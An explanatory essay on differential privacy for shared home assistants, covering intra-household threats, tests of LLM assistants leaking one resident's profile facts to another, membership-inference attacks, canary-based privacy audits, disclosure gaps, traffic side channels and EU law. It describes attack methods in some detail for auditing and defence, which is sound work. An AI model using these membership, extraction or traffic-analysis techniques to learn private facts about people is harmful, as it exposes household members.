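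*Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) explains why ordinary security works badly against people in the same home, who know each other's passwords, can pick up each other's devices and may have power over one another. In one survey it cites, 31% of participants admitted to looking through someone else's phone without permission in the past year. In another, about half of parents said they knew the password to their teenager's email account, and 16% tracked their teenager's location by phone.

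Someone with these motives could ask an assistant ordinary questions. A parent might ask when the teenager got home, and the teenager when the parents usually go to bed. A son might ask how often his mother was up last night because he is worried about her heart. One partner might ask who came to the door while they were away. Levy and Schneier point out that a single act can mix care and control, such as checking when a partner will be home both to start dinner and to find out where they have been. The danger is greatest where there is abuse. In a survey of US domestic violence shelters, 75% had helped people whose abusers had eavesdropped on them using remote tools.

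Designers often overlook these threats. Levy and Schneier cite a review of 40 studies of smart-home security, almost none of which considered a domestic abuser. HomeLLaMA keeps its profiles at home, but Huang and colleagues designed it to protect users from a curious cloud provider, not from one another.

Families don't necessarily want strict separation either. *Further Exploring Communal Technology Use in Smart Homes* (2020) found that people generally expect partners to share access to devices already in the home. Whoever sets up the system usually gets more control. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022) describes an 18-person study by Geeng and Roesner that found smart homes reproduced existing power relations, such as those between parents and children. Visitors have even less say. *Owning and sharing* (Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea, 2021) notes that everyone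 who enters a shared space with a voice assistant becomes an indirect user of it.

### Which protections work inside the home

The table shows what each option guarantees to the grandmother.

| Protection | Formal guarantee? | Against whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model with household-level noise | Yes | Anyone who sees only that model, including her relatives |
| Noisy shared part and exact local part | Yes, joint differential privacy | Other homes, but not residents, visitors or thieves |
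| Strictly separate profiles | Yes, in principle | Other residents, if they never see or hear her results |
| Access rules | No | Residents who ask, if the assistant applies the rules correctly |
| Deletion | Only if the maker retrains without the deleted data | People who see only the new model, and only for the deleted data |

Joint differential privacy could also treat each resident as a unit. The grandmother's assistant could then learn her routine freely, while her data could have only a limited effect on the father's assistant. But with only four people, the noise would make the part their assistants share too inaccurate to be useful. At ε = 1, the published share of residents who get up at night would be off by 25 percentage points on average.

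A better design starts from the pooled model and fits a separate profile to each person's own requests. If the grandmother's data never affect what the father's profile produces, her ε against him is zero. This requires the device to recognise every speaker correctly and keep each person's results private. It can't keep a hallway light private, because anyone who is awake can see it.

Most assistants that keep separate profiles also let one language model read all of them, which removes the guarantee. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) tested what happens when one person asks such an assistant about another. They took 80 fictional people from an existing dataset, added some facts to their profiles and generated conversations between pairs of them. Each person revealed four facts in conversation, and four others appeared only in the profile.

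With both people's profiles, one model, Qwen3.6, gave away an unrevealed fact in 45.3% of its answers. With only the questioner's profile, it stated such a fact in 3.3% of its answers, by coincidence. It never confused the two people, so attributing facts to the right person did not stop it from sharing them.

Telling Qwen3.6 to use only what people had said aloud reduced disclosures on questions about unrevealed facts from 47.5% to 24.4%. A stricter instruction, which said that profiles were confidential, reduced them to 8.8%, but the model then answered only 20.5% of questions about facts the person had already revealed, down from 75%. Al-Ratrout and colleagues chose models small enough to run on one graphics card, and stronger models might follow such instructions better.

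*GateMem* (2026) tested larger models and explicit access rules, using fictional histories in which about ten people shared a household assistant. With the full history available, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 73% of legitimate questions but failed 17% of the access tests. In setups that searched the history for relevant entries instead, taking the access rules into account reduced access failures from 19% to 15%, but it also reduced correct answers to legitimate questions from 51% to 39%. The lowest access failure rate in any household test was 9.8%, from a setup that answered only 35% of legitimate questions correctly.

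A refusal can reveal the answer, just as a withheld record can. If the assistant says "nobody was up" after quiet nights but refuses to discuss other nights, residents can infer from a refusal that someone was up.

Rules about individual facts also miss secrets that emerge from combining those facts. Suppose the grandmother asks for a reminder about an appointment with Dr Shah, and weeks later the mother asks for directions to Dr Shah's heart clinic. Together, the requests suggest that the grandmother has a heart condition, though neither does alone. For *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) created 288 test cases in which the full history implies a sensitive connection but no single session does. An assistant can't label such a secret when it stores the first request, because the second hasn't happened yet.

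Deletion has similar problems. In *GateMem*'s household tests, GPT-5.4 failed 11% of those on facts that users had asked it to forget. The tests checked only what the assistant said, so a system that passed them all could still have the facts stored.

If the maker retrains the local part from scratch without the deleted recordings, the new version doesn't depend on them. But the father may have seen how the old version behaved. If the grandmother deletes her night-time requests and the hallway light stops coming on at three, he can tell that something was deleted and roughly what it was.

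## How do real attacks compare with what epsilon allows?

Researchers can test a model's privacy by attacking it themselves and measuring how much they learn. They usually learn far less than epsilon allows, and they disagree about why.

### How a membership test works

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a company trained a language model on the sentence "Grandma's heart tablets are behind the blue teapot". The attacker starts with the model's loss on the sentence, which is high if the model gives the sentence a low probability. Training on a sentence lowers its loss. But a low loss alone proves little, because a model also has a low loss on common requests such as "turn on the kitchen light", whether or not it was trained on them.

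The attacker therefore trains reference models of the same kind, some with the sentence and some without it. Say their losses average 3.0 with the sentence and 3.6 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the company's model has a loss of 2.9, that loss is about 400 times as likely if the sentence was in the training data as if it wasn't.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to run this test at a realistic scale. Adding reference models improved the attack, but going from 128 to 256 made almost no difference. A version that needs less computation uses one reference model, such as the public model that the company fine-tuned. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks without a reference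 model do little better than guessing on fine-tuned models.

### Why the average can mislead

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training example higher than a random example the model wasn't trained on. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack has an AUC of 1.

Two attacks with the same AUC can pose very different risks to the people affected. Suppose one attack recognises 5% of the participating homes with certainty and guesses about the rest, which gives it an AUC of 0.525. Another attack could have the same AUC by doing very slightly better than guessing on every home. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first attack identifies about 6% of participants and the second only 1.3%. If the grandmother's unusual requests put her home among the recognisable 5%, the AUC is not a useful guide to her risk, because it averages over all homes.

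False alarms also matter more when few of the candidates took part. If an attacker checks a million homes, of which 10,000 contributed data, a false-positive rate of 10% produces 99,000 false alarms. A rate of 1% still produces 9,900, almost as many as the homes that contributed.

### From an attack to a lower limit on ε

An auditor can rearrange the earlier limit on the true-positive rate to get a lower limit on ε:

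ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

If an attack catches 4.7% of participants at a false-positive rate of 1%, then ε must be at least ln 4.7, or about 1.5, ignoring δ and sampling error, because the attack could not have done this well under a smaller ε.

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal also give a second inequality, for attacks that are good at ruling people out. If an attack misses only 1% of participants but wrongly flags half of non-participants as participants, the formula above gives an ε of only 0.7. The second inequality gives ln((1 − 0.5)/0.01), or 3.9, and the auditor can use the larger value.

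Google's latest keyboard model allows at most the same 4.7% true-positive rate at this false-positive rate. Even the best possible attack would therefore give a lower limit on ε of only 1.5, although the model's ε is 4.1. An auditor who knows that the noise is Gaussian can avoid this underestimate by estimating μ instead, as Φ⁻¹(true-positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate). This gives 0.65, almost exactly the model's μ of 0.66.

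Sampling error also reduces the lower limit on ε that an audit can establish. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 participants and 1,000 outsiders, and the attack flags 47 participants and 10 outsiders. With 95% confidence, the true rates could be as close as 3.5% and 1.8%, so the lower limit falls from 1.5 to 0.64. With 100,000 people in each group and the same flag rates, it would be 1.46.

Many published audits get this step wrong. The auditors try several thresholds for the attack's score, keep the one that gives the largest ε, and calculate the confidence level as if they had tried only one. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026), Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues recalculated earlier results and got lower limits on ε that were 5% to 93% smaller. Without the correction, audits exceeded the theoretical maximum up to four times as often as their stated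 confidence allowed, which could lead a regulator to accuse a company whose software works correctly. An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one part of the data and calculating the limit on the rest.

### Audits with planted examples

Auditors usually plant artificial examples, called canaries, in the training data so that they know exactly which ones went in and don't put anyone's real secrets at risk. The traditional audit trains hundreds or thousands of models, some with one canary and some without it, which is too expensive for a large model.

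A newer method needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it, and later uses the model to guess how each coin landed. With pure differential privacy at ε = 1, each guess can be right at most 73% of the time. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, ε is probably around 2.2 (ln 9), and at least 1.6 with 95% confidence.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from a single training run. Its auditor sees the noisy gradient at every step of DP-SGD. Each canary's gradient affects only one parameter, so the auditor can add up that parameter's noisy gradient values over the whole of training. With the settings of one 2,500-step example, the sum is on average 1.56 standard deviations higher if the canary was included. The auditor fits one bell curve to the sums for included canaries and another to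 the rest, then calculates ε from the two curves.

They tested this on an image classifier with a theoretical ε of 8, using 5,000 canaries. Their lower limit on ε was 6.65, compared with 4.70 and 3.33 for two earlier single-run methods. They also deliberately put mistakes in the training software, which still reported an ε of 8.

| Mistake | True ε | Lower limits from the two earlier methods | Lower limit from the new method |
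|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 and 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 and 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 and 9.4 | 16.2 |
| Half the required noise | 22.0 | 5.5 and 9.4 | 15.8 |

Only the new method exceeded 8 in all three faulty runs. Finding such faults may be the most practical use of an audit, because a proof cannot reveal a programming error.

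The same approach works for DP-FTRL and matrix factorisation, the methods used to train Google's keyboard models. The auditor combines the traces a canary leaves in different rounds and gives the stronger ones more weight. In the two-round example from the section on training, the weaker second trace would get half the weight of the first.

The attacker's access makes a large difference. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports single-run audits of image classifiers, also at ε = 8, that used canary images instead of artificial gradients. The lower limit on ε was about 0.15 with random images and 0.39 with images designed to be easy to detect. Some of the gap between these figures and 8 may come from the method, since *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that single-run audits do not always approach the true ε,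 however good the attack is.

### Attacks on language models

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on emails from the energy company Enron. They had a language model write the canaries at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its word choices more random. This produced unusual but mostly readable emails, which a model memorises more easily than random words. When each canary appeared ten times in the training data, an attacker with the 12-billion-parameter model fine-tuned without differential privacy could identify the best canaries perfectly.

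In another test, the attacker saw only 100,000 synthetic emails written by the fine-tuned model, trained a second model on them, and ran the membership test on that model. This attack identified up to 33% of the canaries at a false-positive rate of 1%, so releasing synthetic text instead of a model doesn't by itself protect the people in the training data.

In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked models they had fine-tuned with differential privacy. They report high attack success at ε = 8 when the attacker has a reference model fine-tuned on similar private data, and almost none when the only reference is the public model.

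| Model and data | ε | What the attacker has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, web text (Hayes and colleagues) | None | The model's loss and 128 reference models | AUC 0.55 to 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned language models, six text datasets (*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*) | None | The model's loss and a reference model | Average AUC 0.83; 19.8% true positives at 1% false positives on one dataset |
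| Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, Enron emails, ten copies of each canary (Mitchell and colleagues) | None | Synthetic emails only | Up to 33% true positives at 1% false positives |
| Pythia with 1 billion parameters, six text datasets (Marek and colleagues) | 8 | A reference model fine-tuned on similar data | Average AUC 0.73 to 0.78 |
| The same | 8 | The public model as reference | Average AUC 0.51 to 0.55 |

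The fourth row may overstate how well the attack detects membership. Pure differential privacy allows a maximum AUC of e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.525 at ε = 0.1, and a small δ barely changes it. Yet with the same attack at ε = 0.1, Marek and colleagues report average AUCs of 0.61 to 0.64, and 0.80 in one case. Membership alone can't explain those values if the training software worked correctly. The attack may have picked up some other difference between the two sets of texts, or an effect of how the researchers trained the reference model. The same effect may have raised the scores at ε = 8.

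Hayes and colleagues found that repetition increases the risk. When they trained a model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Examples seen late in training also tended to be easier to detect. Both findings matter for a home assistant because a family repeats its requests and the maker keeps adding recent ones to the training data.

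No recent audit appears to have tested a speech recogniser trained with a meaningful ε on recordings from many homes. The study that trained a traffic classifier across two homes found that attacks performed close to chance even without added noise.

### Can an attacker recover the secret itself?

Suppose an attacker tries to reconstruct the code for the family's front door, and would guess it correctly with probability p from a model trained without the code. The set of models from which the attacker would guess the right code is one of the sets S in the definition, so training on the code can raise the chance of success to at most e^ε · p + δ.

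Under pure differential privacy, the limit on the odds gives a slightly tighter bound. If m codes are equally likely, the attacker's chance of guessing the right one is at most e^ε/(e^ε + m − 1). The protection depends heavily on what the attacker already knows.

| What the attacker knows about the code | Possible codes | Blind guess | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 4 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
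| It has four digits | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 23% |
| It is a day and month | 366 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% | 89% |
| It is one of the four residents' birthdays | 4 | 25% | 48% | 95% | 99.9% |

An ε of 4 gives good protection to a random code and almost none to a birthday that a neighbour could look up. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the grandmother was up last night, is even easier to guess. These limits assume that the code appears in only one protected unit. If ε covers one recording and the family says the code in two, the limit for ε = 8 applies instead of the one for ε = 4.

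Experiments also give the attacker some of the text. Mitchell and colleagues supplied the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a canary and checked whether the model could complete the next ten. Because some phrases are easy to guess, they compared the results with those for canaries the model had never seen. Moderately unusual emails were easier to complete than the more unusual ones that were easiest to detect, since a model must be able to produce a text before it can leak it.

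Another measure, called exposure, ranks the planted secret among other possible secrets by the probability the model gives them. It equals log₂ of the number of possible secrets minus log₂ of the planted secret's rank, so a secret that comes first out of 1,024 has an exposure of 10. A secret with a random rank has an average exposure of about 1.44, which is also roughly what Marek and colleagues measured at ε = 0.1. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) recommends reporting a lower limit on ε alongside exposure.

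Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that an example was in the training data and how easily they could extract it, so a good result on one kind of attack doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

### Does a large ε protect people in practice?

Some researchers and companies defend large values of ε by pointing out that attacks achieve much less than the theory allows. In an extreme example, Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Gemma model with so little noise that its guarantee was μ ≈ 13,000, or about 570 under more realistic assumptions about how often training used each example. Both values are useless as guarantees. But every earlier type of canary gave a measured μ below 1.35, and even a tiny amount of noise made the attacks considerably less successful.

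The opposing view is that the attacks are still poor. In the same experiment, the new canaries produced a value above 1.35, a level at which an attack can identify 75% of participants while wrongly flagging 25% of non-participants. An auditor using only the older canaries would have missed this. The three audits of the image classifier also support this view. Its training did not change, but the lower limit on ε doubled from 3.33 to 6.65 because the auditing method improved. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) also obtained higher limits just by using a stronger membership test.

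The result of 6.65 shows that an ε of 8 is not very pessimistic for an attacker who sees every noisy gradient and can choose the canary's gradient. So whether a large ε works well in practice depends mostly on what real attackers can see.

For a pooled assistant model, that claim is plausible but fragile. A stranger who can only talk to a speaker sees much less than the auditor did. Someone who copies the parameters from several successive versions sees more, and the maker may see every noisy update. Marek and colleagues point out that public starting models also make it easier for attackers to build good reference models. Nobody has proved that an attacker who has only the finished model can't do better than today's attackers.

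### What a failed attack does not show

An audit gives a lower limit on ε, so a result of 0.4 means the true value is at least 0.4 and could be much higher. Mitchell and colleagues call low measured leakage "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for privacy, and recommend also using formal methods such as DP-SGD.

Some audits use too few canaries to detect a problem, however bad it is. With 100 included canaries and 100 excluded ones, even a perfect attack can prove only that ε is at least 3.3, because zero false alarms among 100 excluded canaries is still consistent with a false-positive rate of 3.6%. To show that ε exceeds 8 this way, the auditor would need about 11,000 of each. Agrawal and colleagues can do it with 5,000 in total because they assume that the scores follow bell curves, an assumption they checked for their own canaries.

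A failed attack is also evidence only about the examples it tested. If the canaries are ordinary requests for music, the failure is weak evidence that the model protects a sentence only the grandmother would say. An auditor should at least check that the same attack succeeds on a model trained without noise.

### An audit for a whole household

Most audits plant one example and test one protected unit. A family's secrets recur in data from several people and devices, so a maker that promises an ε for each device could pass such an audit while exposing households.

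Mitchell and colleagues suggest repeating canaries to test secrets that small groups share. In their test with synthetic emails, the attack caught 2.4% of one type of canary at a false-positive rate of 1% when each appeared three times, and 33% when each appeared ten times. Those were identical copies in a model trained without differential privacy, but a maker could extend the idea to homes:

1. Invent 6,000 households, each with three devices and a secret of its own, such as an unusual reminder about a relative's tablets. Have several residents mention the secret in different words.
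2. Flip a coin for each household. Put the data from all three of its devices into training, or leave all of it out.
3. Let the invented devices take part under the same rules as real ones, including the clip limit and the gap between rounds.
4. After training, add up the membership scores for everything the household said, and apply a threshold chosen beforehand on separate households.
5. Repeat the audit with the secret on only one device per household, and compare the results.

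For speech models, the maker could use synthetic voices and measure the recogniser's loss on the audio.

Suppose the model has the same privacy budget as Google's keyboard. An attack with a false-positive rate of 1% could then identify at most 4.7% of single devices and 36% of households with three devices. If an audit correctly identifies 600 of 3,000 households in the training data and wrongly flags 30 of 3,000 outside it, the household's μ is at least 1.3 with 95% confidence. Group privacy allows a μ of up to 1.97, so this result is consistent with the guarantee, but it shows that the household has much less protection than the published figure for one device suggests. If an audit reliably found a household μ above 1.97, the device guarantee itself would be false.

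*Beyond Membership* (2025) describes audits that swap one record for another in models whose guarantee covers only adding or removing a record. In models trained from scratch on one dataset, the measured leakage exceeded the stated ε. The guarantee still held, because the stated ε does not limit leakage under a swap.

The audit is useful only if the invented families resemble real ones. If all three devices repeat the same sentence on the same day, the test may overstate the risk. If the secret appears only once on each device, it may miss the risk from a routine that lasts for years. The maker could vary how closely the devices match and how often the secret appears. With millions of real devices in training, about 9,000 invented ones should have little effect on the finished model.

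## What does a published epsilon leave out?

An audit can test whether a model meets its stated ε, but a household also needs to know what that ε covers. Google explained this in unusual detail for two keyboard models, in an appendix to a 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues on using synthetic chats to improve training. The model for India had ρ = 0.42, which gives ε = 5.95 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The US model had ρ = 0.5 and ε = 6.55.

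### One disclosure, line by line

| Item | What Google disclosed | What it means for users |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Central noise, with Google trusted to add it correctly | ε doesn't limit what Google itself can learn |
| Data covered | All "well-behaved" phones, in a single training run | Other runs on the same phones add to the loss |
| Tuning and model selection | Not counted | The final model also depends on user data in ways that ε ignores |
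| Output | Every noisy gradient, and so every intermediate model | Collecting all the versions from one run doesn't weaken the guarantee |
| Unit | All the data on one device | Someone with two phones needs group privacy |
| Neighbouring datasets | One phone's updates replaced by zeros | ε hides whether a phone contributed better than it hides what was on it |
| Participation | A timer on each phone limits how often it joins | The phone has to keep to the limit |
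| Means of checking | Core code and key parts of the system are public | Outsiders can't confirm that Google's servers ran that code |

The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on how it defines neighbouring datasets. The US model has μ = 1 for adding or removing one phone, so at a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack can detect at most 9% of the phones that took part. But an observer may already know that a phone took part and want to learn which of two possible histories it contained. Swapping one history for the other amounts to a removal plus an addition, so μ doubles to 2 and the limit rises to 37%. For a home assistant, what the data contain is usually more sensitive than whether the device took part. People may already assume that a hallway device contributed, but not know whether its data include a month of bad nights.

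A phone's privacy guarantee depends on the phone following the algorithm, including the limit on how often it joins training. If a software fault makes one phone join too often, the other phones keep their guarantees, but that phone can lose its own, and its owner would probably never find out.

An epsilon for a single training run also leaves out any other runs that use data from the same phone. Google trained two US models with the same privacy settings, starting from different public texts, and compared them on live keyboards. A phone that took part in both runs has a total ρ of 1 and an ε of 9.6, up from 6.55 for one run. The best attack on the two models together could detect 18% of such phones.

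### The tuning that nobody counted

Google also used people's phones to choose the text for the first, "public" stage of training. Wu and colleagues trained models on several public and synthetic datasets, then tested each one on more than 100,000 phones to measure how often it predicted the next word people typed. The best US model was right 14.52% of the time and the next best 14.25%. Google started the private training from the best model, so even the public stage depended slightly on private data.

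The leak is probably tiny. If every phone counts equally, one phone can move an average over 100,000 phones by at most 0.001 percentage points, and the top two models were 0.27 points apart. Google could even have included the choice of model in the guarantee by adding a little noise to each measurement. Laplace noise with ε = 0.1 per measurement would have had a scale of 0.01 points, which is less than the day-to-day variation in the results.

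A company that tested versions of an assistant in 200 homes would have no such margin. One home could move the average by half a percentage point, which might change which version wins.

### What the 2026 system changed

Daly and colleagues describe a system that runs a public program in protected hardware. With this system, users no longer have to rely on Google's word about the noise, but they still have to trust several other things.

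The hardware can prove which program ran, but not that the program protects anyone. Daly and colleagues leave it to the program's author to ensure that the results are anonymous. Their paper includes a short demonstration program that adds a random whole number from −10 to 10 to a total before releasing it. Suppose the total is 101 with the grandmother's data and 100 without. The program then outputs 111 one time in 21 if her data are included, and never if they aren't, so that output proves she took part. The example only illustrates how the interface works, but the hardware would certify it just as it certifies a good program, so somebody competent has to read the code.

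A company can also keep secret a step that processes each person's data separately, such as a rule for picking sentences to train on. Auditors can't read the rule, but they can check that the public program limits each person's contribution after applying it. That limit keeps the rule from weakening the formal guarantee. The rule could still leak information through a side channel, an unintended signal such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses. An ε for the finished model doesn't cover such signals.

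Side channels have already turned up in a related system, Private AI Compute, which Google uses to answer AI requests in protected cloud hardware. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the security company NCC Group found that the timing of traffic through a relay meant to hide users' identities could reveal those identities under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because many people use the system at once, which makes the timing noisy. That may be true, but the noise comes from other people's traffic, and no ε measures the protection it gives. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which describes Apple's use of protected hardware in Google's data centres, states that Apple doesn't rely on that hardware alone to stop side-channel attacks.

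### The official checklist

In the announcement of its March 2025 guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of a software vendor that promises it will be "impossible" to re-identify anyone in a database. No ε above zero supports that promise, because some chance of a correct guess always remains.

The guidelines by Near and colleagues arrange the questions in a pyramid and add a list of "privacy hazards", common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226* lists the parts of the pyramid as ε and δ, the unit of privacy, the algorithm, utility, bias, the trust model, security and data collection. Each layer depends on the ones below it, so a small ε does little to protect the grandmother if a hacker can download her recordings.

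Google's appendix covers ε and δ, the unit, the algorithm and the trust model well, but it omits security and bias (whether the system works worse for some groups). The paper's own results show why bias should be included. Starting from the synthetic chats reduced the share of words that people had to correct by 0.64% in the United States but only 0.05% in India, at a similar level of privacy.

### What no training budget covers

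Suppose the grandmother asks the hallway device for a light at three in the morning. Depending on the product, her request may leave:

- a burst of encrypted internet traffic;
- a recording in the maker's cloud;
- an entry in the activity log;
- a note in the assistant's memory that somebody likes the light dim;
- a camera's description of a person in the hallway, which an evening summary may repeat;
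- a contribution to the next pooled model.

The model's ε covers only the last of these traces. If the maker had never trained on her data, her ε would be zero, but the other traces would still exist.

Adding noise to most of these copies would defeat their purpose. A log with invented entries can't show why the light came on, and a memory that is often wrong is worse than none. Encryption, access rules and deletion have to protect them instead.

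The amount of raw data in the cloud is also likely to grow. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) argues that an assistant that anticipates people's needs has to process sensitive data such as surrounding audio, end-to-end encrypted messages and the contents of the screen. Google used to process such data on the device and now proposes to process it in protected hardware in the cloud. This may be secure, but a privacy budget for training a model does not cover it.

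### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides what a device sends, but not when it sends or how much. An internet provider can see a burst of data when someone speaks to a voice assistant and very little while the family is on holiday.

In *Safeguarding User-Centric Privacy in Smart Homes*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how much an observer could learn from traffic rates alone. They trained many attack models to recognise 13 activities, using data on 31 devices from five homes and buildings. They scored each attack with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. The best attacks averaged 0.956, with 0.977 for recognising that someone was talking to Alexa and 0.953 for recognising that there was a baby in the home.

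These scores probably overstate the danger in an ordinary home. Yu and colleagues reported the score of their most successful attack model for each activity. They recorded traffic in two private townhouses, with two and four residents, and in a laboratory where four graduate students used the devices. The other three datasets were public. They labeled the activities in those with a script that searched for spikes in the traffic, so the "correct" answers came partly from the same signal that the attacks used. But even a much less accurate attack could still reveal that the hallway device is busy every night at three.

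PrivacyGuard, a defence that runs on a home router or hub, learns what each device's traffic normally looks like, inserts realistic fake bursts at plausible times and partly evens out the real ones. Attacks meant to detect whether anyone was home scored 0.22 on average against PrivacyGuard, compared with 0.47 against an earlier defence. PrivacyGuard added about 27 megabytes of traffic per device per day. The strongest attacks on individual activities still scored up to 0.46, which fell to 0.20 when 95% of the traffic was artificial.

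Yu and colleagues write that PrivacyGuard achieves approximate differential privacy, the version with a δ. But they leave the proof outside the scope of their paper and don't give an ε or a δ for PrivacyGuard. Neither value can be inferred from failed attacks. The paper also uses ε in "ε-security", where it means the chance that a defence fails to stop an attack. In its comparison of earlier defences, this chance ranges from 3.4% to 87%, and the 3.4% does not mean a privacy budget of 0.034.

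### What people understand when they hear "differential privacy"

Most customers will never read an appendix. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments on how people respond to shorter explanations of differential privacy. American participants imagined they had installed a health app. In the experiments on sharing, the app asked them 14 personal questions, half of them highly sensitive. The researchers adapted some of the explanations from ones published by companies such as Apple and Google and by the US Census Bureau.

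Participants were more willing to answer sensitive questions after reading that differential privacy would protect them. But when the description defined differential privacy or explained how the noise worked, they were no more willing to share under local noise than under central noise, although only local noise protects them from the company. When the description explained whether they had to trust the company, they shared more under local noise and answered questions about the protection more accurately.

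Only 13% of participants in one of the experiments said the description was hard to understand. Finding an explanation clear is therefore a poor sign that it has worked.

The choices were hypothetical, and people may behave differently with a real app. The experiments also varied the wording rather than the size of ε. Xiong and colleagues doubt that ordinary users can choose an ε themselves, and expect them to rely on experts to judge whether a company's value is appropriate. This is reasonable, but the words "protected by differential privacy" can then persuade people to share more whether ε is 1 or, as in Apple's small-scale speech experiment, 120 million.

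People seem to want strong protection when they can choose it. Xiong and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bullek and colleagues in which participants chose how much to randomise their own answers. Three quarters chose the most randomisation, while one in five chose the least, mainly saying they wanted to answer truthfully.

### Does an epsilon make a model anonymous in law?

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to anonymous data, so companies have a strong reason to claim that a trained model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, set out how to judge such claims in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

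A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data the developer used, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their personal data from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. They may demand more evidence for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can access.

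Differential privacy counts in a developer's favour. The EDPB tells authorities to check for "appropriate and effective privacy-preserving techniques" and gives differential privacy as the example. But it says no single item on its list of checks is conclusive, and it sets no threshold for ε. It also tells authorities to look at code reviews, tests and documentation. If the documents don't show that the measures worked, an authority can find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

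The EDPB warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks, whereas the differential privacy proof behind an ε also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the law protects people, so the proof has to cover all of a person's data. An ε for one device isn't enough if the grandmother's voice is in the data from three devices. The EDPB also requires the likelihood of obtaining her data to be "insignificant" but gives no number, so two authorities could disagree about whether an ε of 5 is low enough.

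Home-adapted models will be harder to classify as anonymous. The EDPB considers that a model can't be anonymous if its purpose is to provide personal data about the people it learned from. One of its examples is a model trained on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. A model trained on a family's history to report when the teenager came home would not be anonymous for the same reason.

Under newer draft guidance, whether data are anonymous depends on who holds them. The EDPB adopted the draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), in July. It will replace guidance from 2014 once it is final, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data are anonymous if no one can isolate a person's record,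 link it to other data or infer something about the person. If any of these is possible, the data need further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

Under this approach, a pooled speech model might be anonymous for a stranger who buys the same speaker but not for the maker, which also has the recordings. A contractor that trains the model for the maker isn't exempt from the law just because it doesn't know any of the customers, since the maker's knowledge counts for both.

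The EDPB notes that even if a model is anonymous, the GDPR still applies to personal data that a company collects while people use it. The GDPR therefore applies to the assistant's recordings and logs that ε doesn't cover.

### A specimen statement for a home assistant

A useful statement would begin with the practical consequence, which people understand best, and then give experts enough detail to check it. The company and numbers in this example are invented.

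| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| In plain words | Someone may study a year of our models and statistics to find out from your household's data whether anybody gets up at night. If they accept a 1% chance of a false alarm, they have at most a 5.3% chance of detecting it when it is true. |
| Mechanism | Central Gaussian noise, added in protected hardware. We train models with DP-FTRL and matrix factorisation. |
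| Unit | One household, including guests. The guarantee compares your household's data with any other data it could have produced. |
| Devices per home | Any number on one account. We combine their updates and limit the total, so extra devices don't weaken the guarantee. |
| Period | One calendar year, counting every release. |
| Budget | ρ = 0.25, which gives ε = 5.1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. |
| How we use it | Four speech models at ρ = 0.05 each, usage statistics at 0.04, and tuning and model selection at 0.01. |
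| Total after five years | ρ = 1.25 and ε = 12. The 5.3% rises to 23%. |
| Other releases | We publish nothing else computed from household data. Other companies' devices in your home have their own budgets, which add to ours. |
| Not covered | Recordings, activity logs, memories, summaries, camera descriptions and internet traffic; what residents can learn from the assistant; what anyone can infer about you from other households' data. |
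| What you have to trust | The protected hardware, including its resistance to side channels, and our records of which devices belong to your home. |
| Means of checking | The training and statistics programs are in a public log. They share one running total for each household and stop at ρ = 0.25 a year. An outside laboratory tests the system every year with invented households and publishes the results. |

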